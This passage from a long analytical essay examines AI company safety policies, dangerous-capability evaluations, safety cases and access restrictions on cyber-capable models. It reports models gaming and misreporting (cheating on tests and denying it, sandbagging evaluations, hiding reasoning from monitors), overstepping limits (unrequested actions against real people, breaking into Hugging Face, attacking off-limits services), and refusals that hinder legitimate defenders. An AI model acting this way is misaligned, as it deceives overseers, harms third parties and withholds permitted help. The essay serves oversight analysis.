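Aysja argued that if the prospect of having to pause tempted Anthropic to understate a danger, that was a reason to doubt that the company could govern itself. Aysja also objected that removing the requirement to pause left Anthropic free to release the dangerous model. Karnofsky replied that everyone feels pressure to avoid admitting unwelcome things, and that this pressure doesn't prove a failure of governance. He added that stricter rules aren't always safer.

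Some invented figures illustrate this disagreement. Suppose that a model really has become dangerous. Under the old policy, there is a 30% chance that the company admits it and, if it does, a 60% chance that it pauses or adds adequate safeguards. The danger therefore leads to action in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of cases. If dropping the promise raises the chance of an honest admission to 90%, the new policy does better only if the company then acts more than 20% of the time, a third of the old rate. Karnofsky's evidence is about whether the company would admit the danger, and the critics' evidence is about whether it would then act, so both sides can be right.

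Mowshowitz expects the response to be weak. He thinks Anthropic will now release models almost regardless of the available safeguards, unless the result would obviously be terrible. He promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November counts somewhat against his prediction, though he may have meant a longer pause. No threshold in the policy required the delay, so it also fits Karnofsky's view that a company can decide to wait without having promised to.

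### When every company's share is small

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic wasn't "contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". Mowshowitz fears that every company will use this excuse, because any company can point to a competitor. The following example shows how all of the companies could be telling the truth.

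Suppose five companies can each build a model that would help terrorists make a biological weapon. The risk of catastrophe is 1% if no company releases its model without strong safeguards, and 10% if one does, because terrorists need only one model. Each further release adds 0.1 percentage points, so the risk is 10.4% if all five companies release their models this way. Each company can then correctly say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. Those five reductions add up to 0.5 points, but the five releases together raised the risk by 9.4 points.

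A pause by one company would achieve almost nothing here. If staying in the race allows a careful company to do research that lowers the total by 0.3 points, pausing alone would make things slightly worse. So Anthropic's argument can be sound for each company while the outcome is terrible for everyone. The argument doesn't cover the company that goes first, since its release adds 9 points. That company has to claim that someone else would soon have done the same. Mowshowitz points out that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only when a competitor had passed a threshold or was about to, and that Anthropic is now willing to go first.

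The safest outcome in the example requires all five companies to hold back. Anthropic tries to leave room for this with three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
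- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment would do much more to keep a safe industry safe than to make an unsafe one safe. If all five companies adopted it, each could wait for strong evidence about the other four, and all of them could release their models without breaking the commitment. An agreement that took effect for everyone at once would avoid this problem, but someone would have to check compliance. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

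OpenAI and Google DeepMind included similar clauses in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI said in its April *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind presented some safeguards in its February *Frontier Safety Framework* as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's second policy, which started from strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them. Anthropic has since moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if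 others do or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is less demanding than it sounds, because in the example every company after the first would come close to meeting it. A better test would be what would happen if every company in the same position made the same decision. By that standard, each release is part of a 9.4-point increase in risk.

Karnofsky doubts that such reasoning could get the companies to cooperate. Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back. Karnofsky doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. If a company would rather race than have everyone stop, no conditional promise will persuade it to stop, and only a government can restrain it. Williams and Freund think that in that case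 Anthropic should have been pushing harder for strong regulation. Karnofsky hopes the new policy will show governments that they "can't leave this up to the companies".

The change may also make it easier for other companies to promise less. Williams and Freund worry that rivals will copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, since he doesn't believe such a policy would have made any leading company pause for long. He would rather have companies compete over the quality of their reports than over the wording of their promises. But a competitor with no interest in safety could publish a thin report and face little more than unfavourable comparisons.

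### Do the Risk Reports change decisions?

Some evidence suggests that written reports affect Anthropic's day-to-day decisions. When the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky says that staff who later wanted to loosen a filter or grant an exemption were often reminded that they would have to explain it in the next update. Risk Reports extend this to all of Anthropic's safeguards, because the company must either follow the practices it describes or disclose important changes.

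The policy's effect on larger decisions is less clear. Anthropic has to state in each report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but a commenter on Karnofsky's post pointed out that nothing requires the chief executive to act on the answer. The policy also doesn't specify what level of risk would be too high. A reader of the August report can't tell whether Anthropic would have decided differently if it had judged itself "unlikely" rather than "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in the worst case.

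Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" in September but still released the new models. That may have been the right decision, since a low risk can be worth taking. Amodei did not justify the November delay by saying that a report had shown the company had crossed a limit. The intrusions by Claude models earlier in the year are a more obvious cause of the delay than the reports.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic could reduce that problem without restoring the old promise. Before each report, it could publish the findings that would lead it to delay a model, spend more on a safeguard, or ask the government to intervene. Outsiders could then compare the report's findings with the company's decisions, and the company could still depart from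 its plan if it explained why.

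## Better evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's Risk Reports depend heavily on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester gives the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, supplies the tools a real user might have, lets it try several times and scores the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how companies plan to use these tests to try to draw out a model's full abilities, usually before release but also during training and after release.

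An evaluation lowers risk only by changing a decision, since testing a model doesn't make it safer. For instance, a company might hold back a model it would otherwise have released, or a hospital might fix its network sooner.

### When a test lowers risk

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A developer that used to release every model now releases only those that pass. Dangerous releases fall from 10% of cases to 2%, although the developer also mistakenly holds back a safe model in 9% of cases. If the test flags only 30% of dangerous models, dangerous releases fall to 7%.

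Even the weak test helps this developer, but it could do harm at a more cautious one. A developer with no test might be worried enough to hold back half its models at random, so that 5% of cases end in a dangerous release. If it then adopts the weak test and releases every model that passes, that figure rises to 7%.

| Policy | Dangerous releases, per 100 models | Safe releases, per 100 models | Chance that a released model is dangerous |
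|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Hold back half at random | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Release what passes the 80% test | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |
| Release what passes the 30% test | 7 | 81 | 8.0% |
| Release half of what passes the 30% test | 3.5 | 40.5 | 8.0% |

If a developer replaces caution with a test, risk falls only if the test catches a larger share of dangerous models than caution would have held back, which here is half. The weak test still has some value to the cautious developer, who can use it to release many more safe models. But a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8%, which is a poor reason to relax. A developer that relaxes anyway is engaging in risk compensation, as critics of the climber's chalk feared climbers would.

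If no decision depends on the test, dangerous releases stay at 10% however accurate it is.

OpenAI's tests changed at least one release in 2026. In September the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the decision but noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A company that cared only about profit might also have held the model back, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

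GPT-6 Astra comes closer to testing that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but responded to the finding by strengthening protections against misuse and isolating the model more strictly inside the company.

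### From task to result: Zero Energy

On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range, called Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range with weak defences, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger defences, and AISI did not plant a route through them.

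The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

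These results don't mean that the models can break into any company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automated protection but no security staff looking for intruders, and it lacked the cloud services that most real companies use. A setup mistake also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, so AISI plans to test one starting position inside the network and one outside in the next version. The results could also be too low, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve a model's performance.

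### Three measurements of one model

In Zero Energy, a model either gains control or fails to, but general ability is harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is how long a person would need for the kind of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

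METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test or used methods the task had ruled out. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
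| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR had also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so two of the three estimates would be unreliable even if the model had never cheated.

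AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it, and the long-term trend is least useful for detecting a model whose abilities depart from that trend.

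In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did better at coding.

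The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap makes the usual charts misleading. He says that tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far worse on messy real work. A measured horizon can therefore be too high, but it can also be too low if testers give a model poor tools or the model doesn't use its full abilities. Overestimating a model wastes time and money, while underestimating one could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

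### Absence and motive

One success proves that a model has an ability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. It would fail 12 times in a row with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 28%,

and testers might then report that it couldn't do the task. An attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

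1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Fifty attempts would cost about $8,400 at the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. Running more attempts can help testers, but attackers may also find better tools or instructions. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team can draw out a model's abilities as fully as the internet will after release, and that developers should set their thresholds accordingly.

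The evidence about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability grew stronger over several months. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. In September, the security company Irregular found that the model could consistently discover and exploit serious flaws, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the abilities it observed did not extend to successfully attacking fully hardened targets. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets and AISI's setup was flawed, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, anyone who took Irregular's finding as proof that hardened networks were safe from the model was probably too reassured.

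Motive is harder to test than behaviour, because a model may act differently once it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI was pushing the model to evade its monitors at the time, so its finding shows that the model can do this but not that it is inclined to.

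Suppose that half the dangerous models in the earlier example recognise the better test and behave well until it is over. The test then catches 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and dangerous releases rise from 2% to 6%, which is worse than holding back half the models at random. The developer would see the share of models flagged fall from 17% to 13% and might conclude that its models were getting safer.

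For this reason, METR wrote that it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer faults. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because a company that noticed and reported these faults would probably have noticed worse ones. Since then, scores have improved. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December. On it, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to raise its score 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate, like Mythos 5.2's in the sandbox test, could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests.

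METR thinks outsiders can't settle the matter with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. Even with that access, they would have to know what a bad aim looks like inside a model, and an account of full alignment would help most with that.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities need a theory of alignment much less when the danger comes from human attackers, who supply the motive themselves. AISI told GPT-6 Astra to attack, so it didn't have to know the model's goals. A success in such a test is strong evidence even without a theory of alignment, but a failure is informative only if the model was really trying.

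### Asking for an argument instead of an alarm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI, proposing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release.

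An evaluation can supply evidence for a safety case, but the developer also has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. If a model had failed 12 times to break into a network, for example, a reviewer would ask how many attempts an attacker could make. Like Anthropic's 2023 policy, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a company that uses tests only to warn of danger proceeds unless the tests reveal a problem.

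A developer can argue that its model couldn't do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent that harm, or that the model wouldn't try. Results like AISI's make it harder to argue that a model lacks the ability. Arguing that a very capable model wouldn't try requires something close to an account of full alignment. For now, developers have to rely mostly on the argument from safeguards.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Starting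 with training makes sense, since a model can do harm before customers use it. The July breach of Hugging Face, for example, took place during an evaluation.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a procedure in which another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, and the company publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident.

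By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI admits that during training it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore keeps training systems off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. This argument is sensible without an account of full alignment, because a model with bad aims can do little damage if it can't escape. But the escape attempts are evaluations, so failed attempts don't prove that escape is impossible. The argument also weakens at release. OpenAI writes that alignment and other controls matter more as models gain wider access, so it relies most on alignment when a mistake could affect the most people.

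Mowshowitz thinks the industry would be far ahead of where it is now if OpenAI fully carried out the plan. But he doubts that the listed steps would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about listing the remaining risks one by one, which can easily miss a danger nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's leaders have since suggested how to decide when companies should have to make such an argument. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on capability limits. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its model passed one. They favour measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity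 figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore pass the intended limit unnoticed unless other evaluations detected the improvement.

### False assurance and public warning

Critics say that evaluations can make dangerous systems look safe. Raconteur reports that testing methods differ between countries, and that some people therefore reject using the tests to call any model safe or unsafe. OpenAI and Anthropic have also objected to the lack of a common standard. But a standard test could miss just as many dangerous models, and AISI's result would be worrying even if no other country used the same range.

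A more serious problem is that the companies control much of the evidence. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, and outside testers often work under restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In November, after a long investigation with access to Anthropic's internal information, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, so readers can't check one of the most important parts of the argument.

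Careful reports also don't guarantee careful decisions. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October that AI firms weren't being "nearly careful enough". He blamed a culture of sprinting from one launch to the next, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, anyone who took those 12 reports as a sign that OpenAI had enough time for safety was mistaken.

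The tests can be dangerous too. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of them took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such harm counts against any reduction in risk the tests achieve.

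Defenders reply that evaluations inform people outside the companies. The UK government says AISI's work helps it understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". AISI had tested more than 30 models by the time it published its first public overview. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that until then the institute had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. Publication matters because a finding that a developer ignores can still lower risk if someone else acts on it.

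Tests give the most useful warnings when a model succeeds at something dangerous. Governments can act on those warnings without treating a pass as permission to go ahead, since a pass can give false assurance.

The NCSC's response to Zero Energy shows how this can work. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also stressed that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading models, so Haigh expects them to have similar abilities during 2027. He told organisations to take systems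 off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours instead of days, and rehearse their response to an attack. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, so some of the organisations that most need it have presumably ignored it before.

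## Restricting who may use a model and for what

Haigh's advice helps only if organisations can follow it before attackers get models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can give organisations some of the time they need by limiting who may use a new model, what it will do for its users, and how much it can do without a person's approval.

### Which limit addresses which threat

In 2026, developers combined several kinds of limits. The examples below come from Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) covers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find software flaws.

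| Limit | Example | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Anthropic gives Mythos models only to organisations it has vetted | People who want to do harm |
| What they may use it for | The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity work | Harmful requests from customers nobody has vetted |
| What it can reach | OpenAI recommends running GPT-6 Cyber in a sandbox | Damage to outside systems, whether the user or the model is at fault |
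| How far it may act alone | A monitor stops Astra when it seems to be exceeding its authority | Harmful actions that nobody asked for |
| When each group gets it | Testers come first, then approved defenders | Faults that appear only in use, and attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet |

Vetting customers keeps out many criminals, but it doesn't stop a model from attacking the wrong computer while working for an honest customer. Keeping a model within its instructions doesn't prevent harm when a customer tells it to commit a crime.

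### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

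Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it judged the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before any wider release, and it planned to try them on a less risky model.

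On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

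Within ten days, Anthropic had nevertheless released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with blunt safeguards. An Anthropic manager quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Opens Up Its Most Powerful AI Model To All* gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding flaws in software. Fable 5 would refuse, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5.

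The US government then used export controls to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic later said, in a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*, that it had been working since 12 June to restore access. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

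On 6 October, Anthropic moved its partners into a larger programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access. By late November, vetted security teams and life scientists could use Mythos 5.2 for $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

In April, Anthropic withheld a whole model, but by November it was selling the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2 and withholding only some uses. Preventing those uses now depends largely on the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, another public model, scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations, scored 61.7%. Someone who got past the filters on Opus 5.5 would have a model that did better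 on this test than one Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell openly.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in August after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, describes two ways the model could cause severe harm. Malicious users could use it to attack well-protected systems, or the model could take harmful actions on its own.

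On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of business customers, including some in Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Within days, paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get a version that refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". Only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions at first. Safety was one reason for releasing the model in stages, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a limited start would also let the company add computing capacity for a very large model.

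For ordinary customers, OpenAI relies partly on the model's own refusals. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated failures may expose the attacker. OpenAI also runs separate filters, looks for misuse afterwards, and makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky. Much of the protection has to come from these other layers, because refusals alone probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

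OpenAI has since widened access. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for work such as penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. It also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue, which is meant for defensive work. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026), Irregular found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI, like Anthropic, is therefore selling the public a model with much the same underlying ability as the one it restricts.

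### How long the benefit lasts

Restricting a model stops being useful once attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

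Suppose that releasing a model without limits would cause one unit of harm a month, and that a restriction averts 80% of it. If an equally capable open model arrives after five months, the restriction averts

0.8 × 5 = 4 units

in all. With a lag of four months it averts 3.2 units, and with a lag of seven months 5.6. Even perfect vetting would avert only five units in five months, so a developer gains less from perfecting its vetting than from having two more months before the open model arrives.

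A rival could end the interval sooner by releasing an equally capable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. So far the leading companies have behaved similarly. In September, for example, Google also gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon. But as in the earlier example of five companies and a biological weapon, one careless release would undo most of what the others had achieved.

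Developers can renew the benefit by restricting each new model in turn. This would keep defenders a few months ahead of most attackers, although the attackers' tools would also keep improving. The value of the lead depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they fix enough flaws in the first five months that the open model causes 0.8 units of harm a month instead of 1. Over the next two years, their work would avert 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 units, more than the restriction averted by keeping the first model from attackers.

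### What defenders have done with the time

By early June, the first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. In its early work with the model, Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have fixed both flaws.

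OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla had already used earlier AI models to strengthen the browser, and it has fixed many of the new flaws. The researchers also developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,270 per flaw, which many criminals could afford if they had the model.

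Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. By June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and fixing flaws to be the bottleneck, and many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write fixes. Anthropic's rules had kept some information inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed them in May so that partners could share their findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

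These results show that early access can be useful, but not how much safer it has made anyone. Both companies have an interest in reporting large numbers of flaws, and nobody knows how many remain or how many attacks the fixes have prevented.

### A measure that hardly depends on alignment

To justify keeping criminals away from Mythos, Anthropic needs to know that the model can find serious flaws, that some people would use it to do harm, and that Anthropic can tell most of those people from honest customers. None of this depends on the model's goals. A successful test can establish the first point, and as for the second, some people wanted to do harm long before AI. An account of full alignment would barely change the decision, because a perfectly obedient model would be more useful to a criminal.

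The other measures considered so far need more theory. A model's failure on an evaluation is informative only if the model was trying, and a delay in training lowers the risk of misalignment only if researchers know how to use the time. Some of the limits in the table also depend partly on alignment. A model's refusals are learned behaviour, and a monitor has to detect when the model does something wrong. OpenAI's monitors work partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

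Vetting customers needs little theory because it deals only with customers. It does nothing about harm a model causes while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so no rule about customers could have prevented it. For Astra, OpenAI added separate internal protections, including encryption of saved copies of the model and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

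A model can also misbehave when an approved customer uses it for an approved purpose. OpenAI tested its cyber models by giving them a hard target surrounded by off-limits services that were deliberately easy to break into. The previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, attacked those services in 5.51% of runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. The improvement came from changing the model, not from choosing customers more carefully. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic found a similar fault in its first public Mythos-class model, which sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals while recognising internally that those actions were problematic.

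Access limits may encourage companies to build more dangerous models. If a company had to choose between selling a model to everyone and selling it to no one, it might hesitate to build one that was too dangerous to release. With access limits, Anthropic could announce that Mythos Preview was unsuitable for general release and, on the same day, set a price for approved customers.

### What restrictions cost

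Restrictions that stop attackers also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Some security researchers complain that even the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

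The calculation should also include the harm that defenders would have prevented if the restriction had not shut them out. If they would have prevented 0.3 units of harm a month, the restriction's benefit over five months falls from 4 units to 2.5. If they would have prevented more than 0.8 units a month, the restriction makes things worse. This could happen with software, because a model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for people who can fix them. It is less likely with biological weapons, because nobody can distribute a defense to the world's population within days.

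Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, roughly one for every thousand that would need it. OpenAI's programme is larger, with thousands of security professionals, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

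Starting with organisations whose failure would hurt the most people is sensible triage. Small organisations also benefit when a large supplier fixes software that everyone uses. But a small hospital still has to secure the systems it set up itself, and it may wait months for tools that large companies already have. The partial return of Mythos 5 in June also put organisations outside the United States at a disadvantage, even though attackers target them too. Some foreign and international bodies have had access at other times. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those added in early June.

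Restrictions also leave a few companies, and the governments that can give them orders, with the strongest tools for both attack and defence. These companies may also know of thousands of unfixed flaws. Vetting customers does not stop a developer's own staff or leaders from misusing a model, although Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that developers of the most capable models guard against insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also decide who counts as a defender, because making that decision gives a company a great deal of power over its customers and their competitors.

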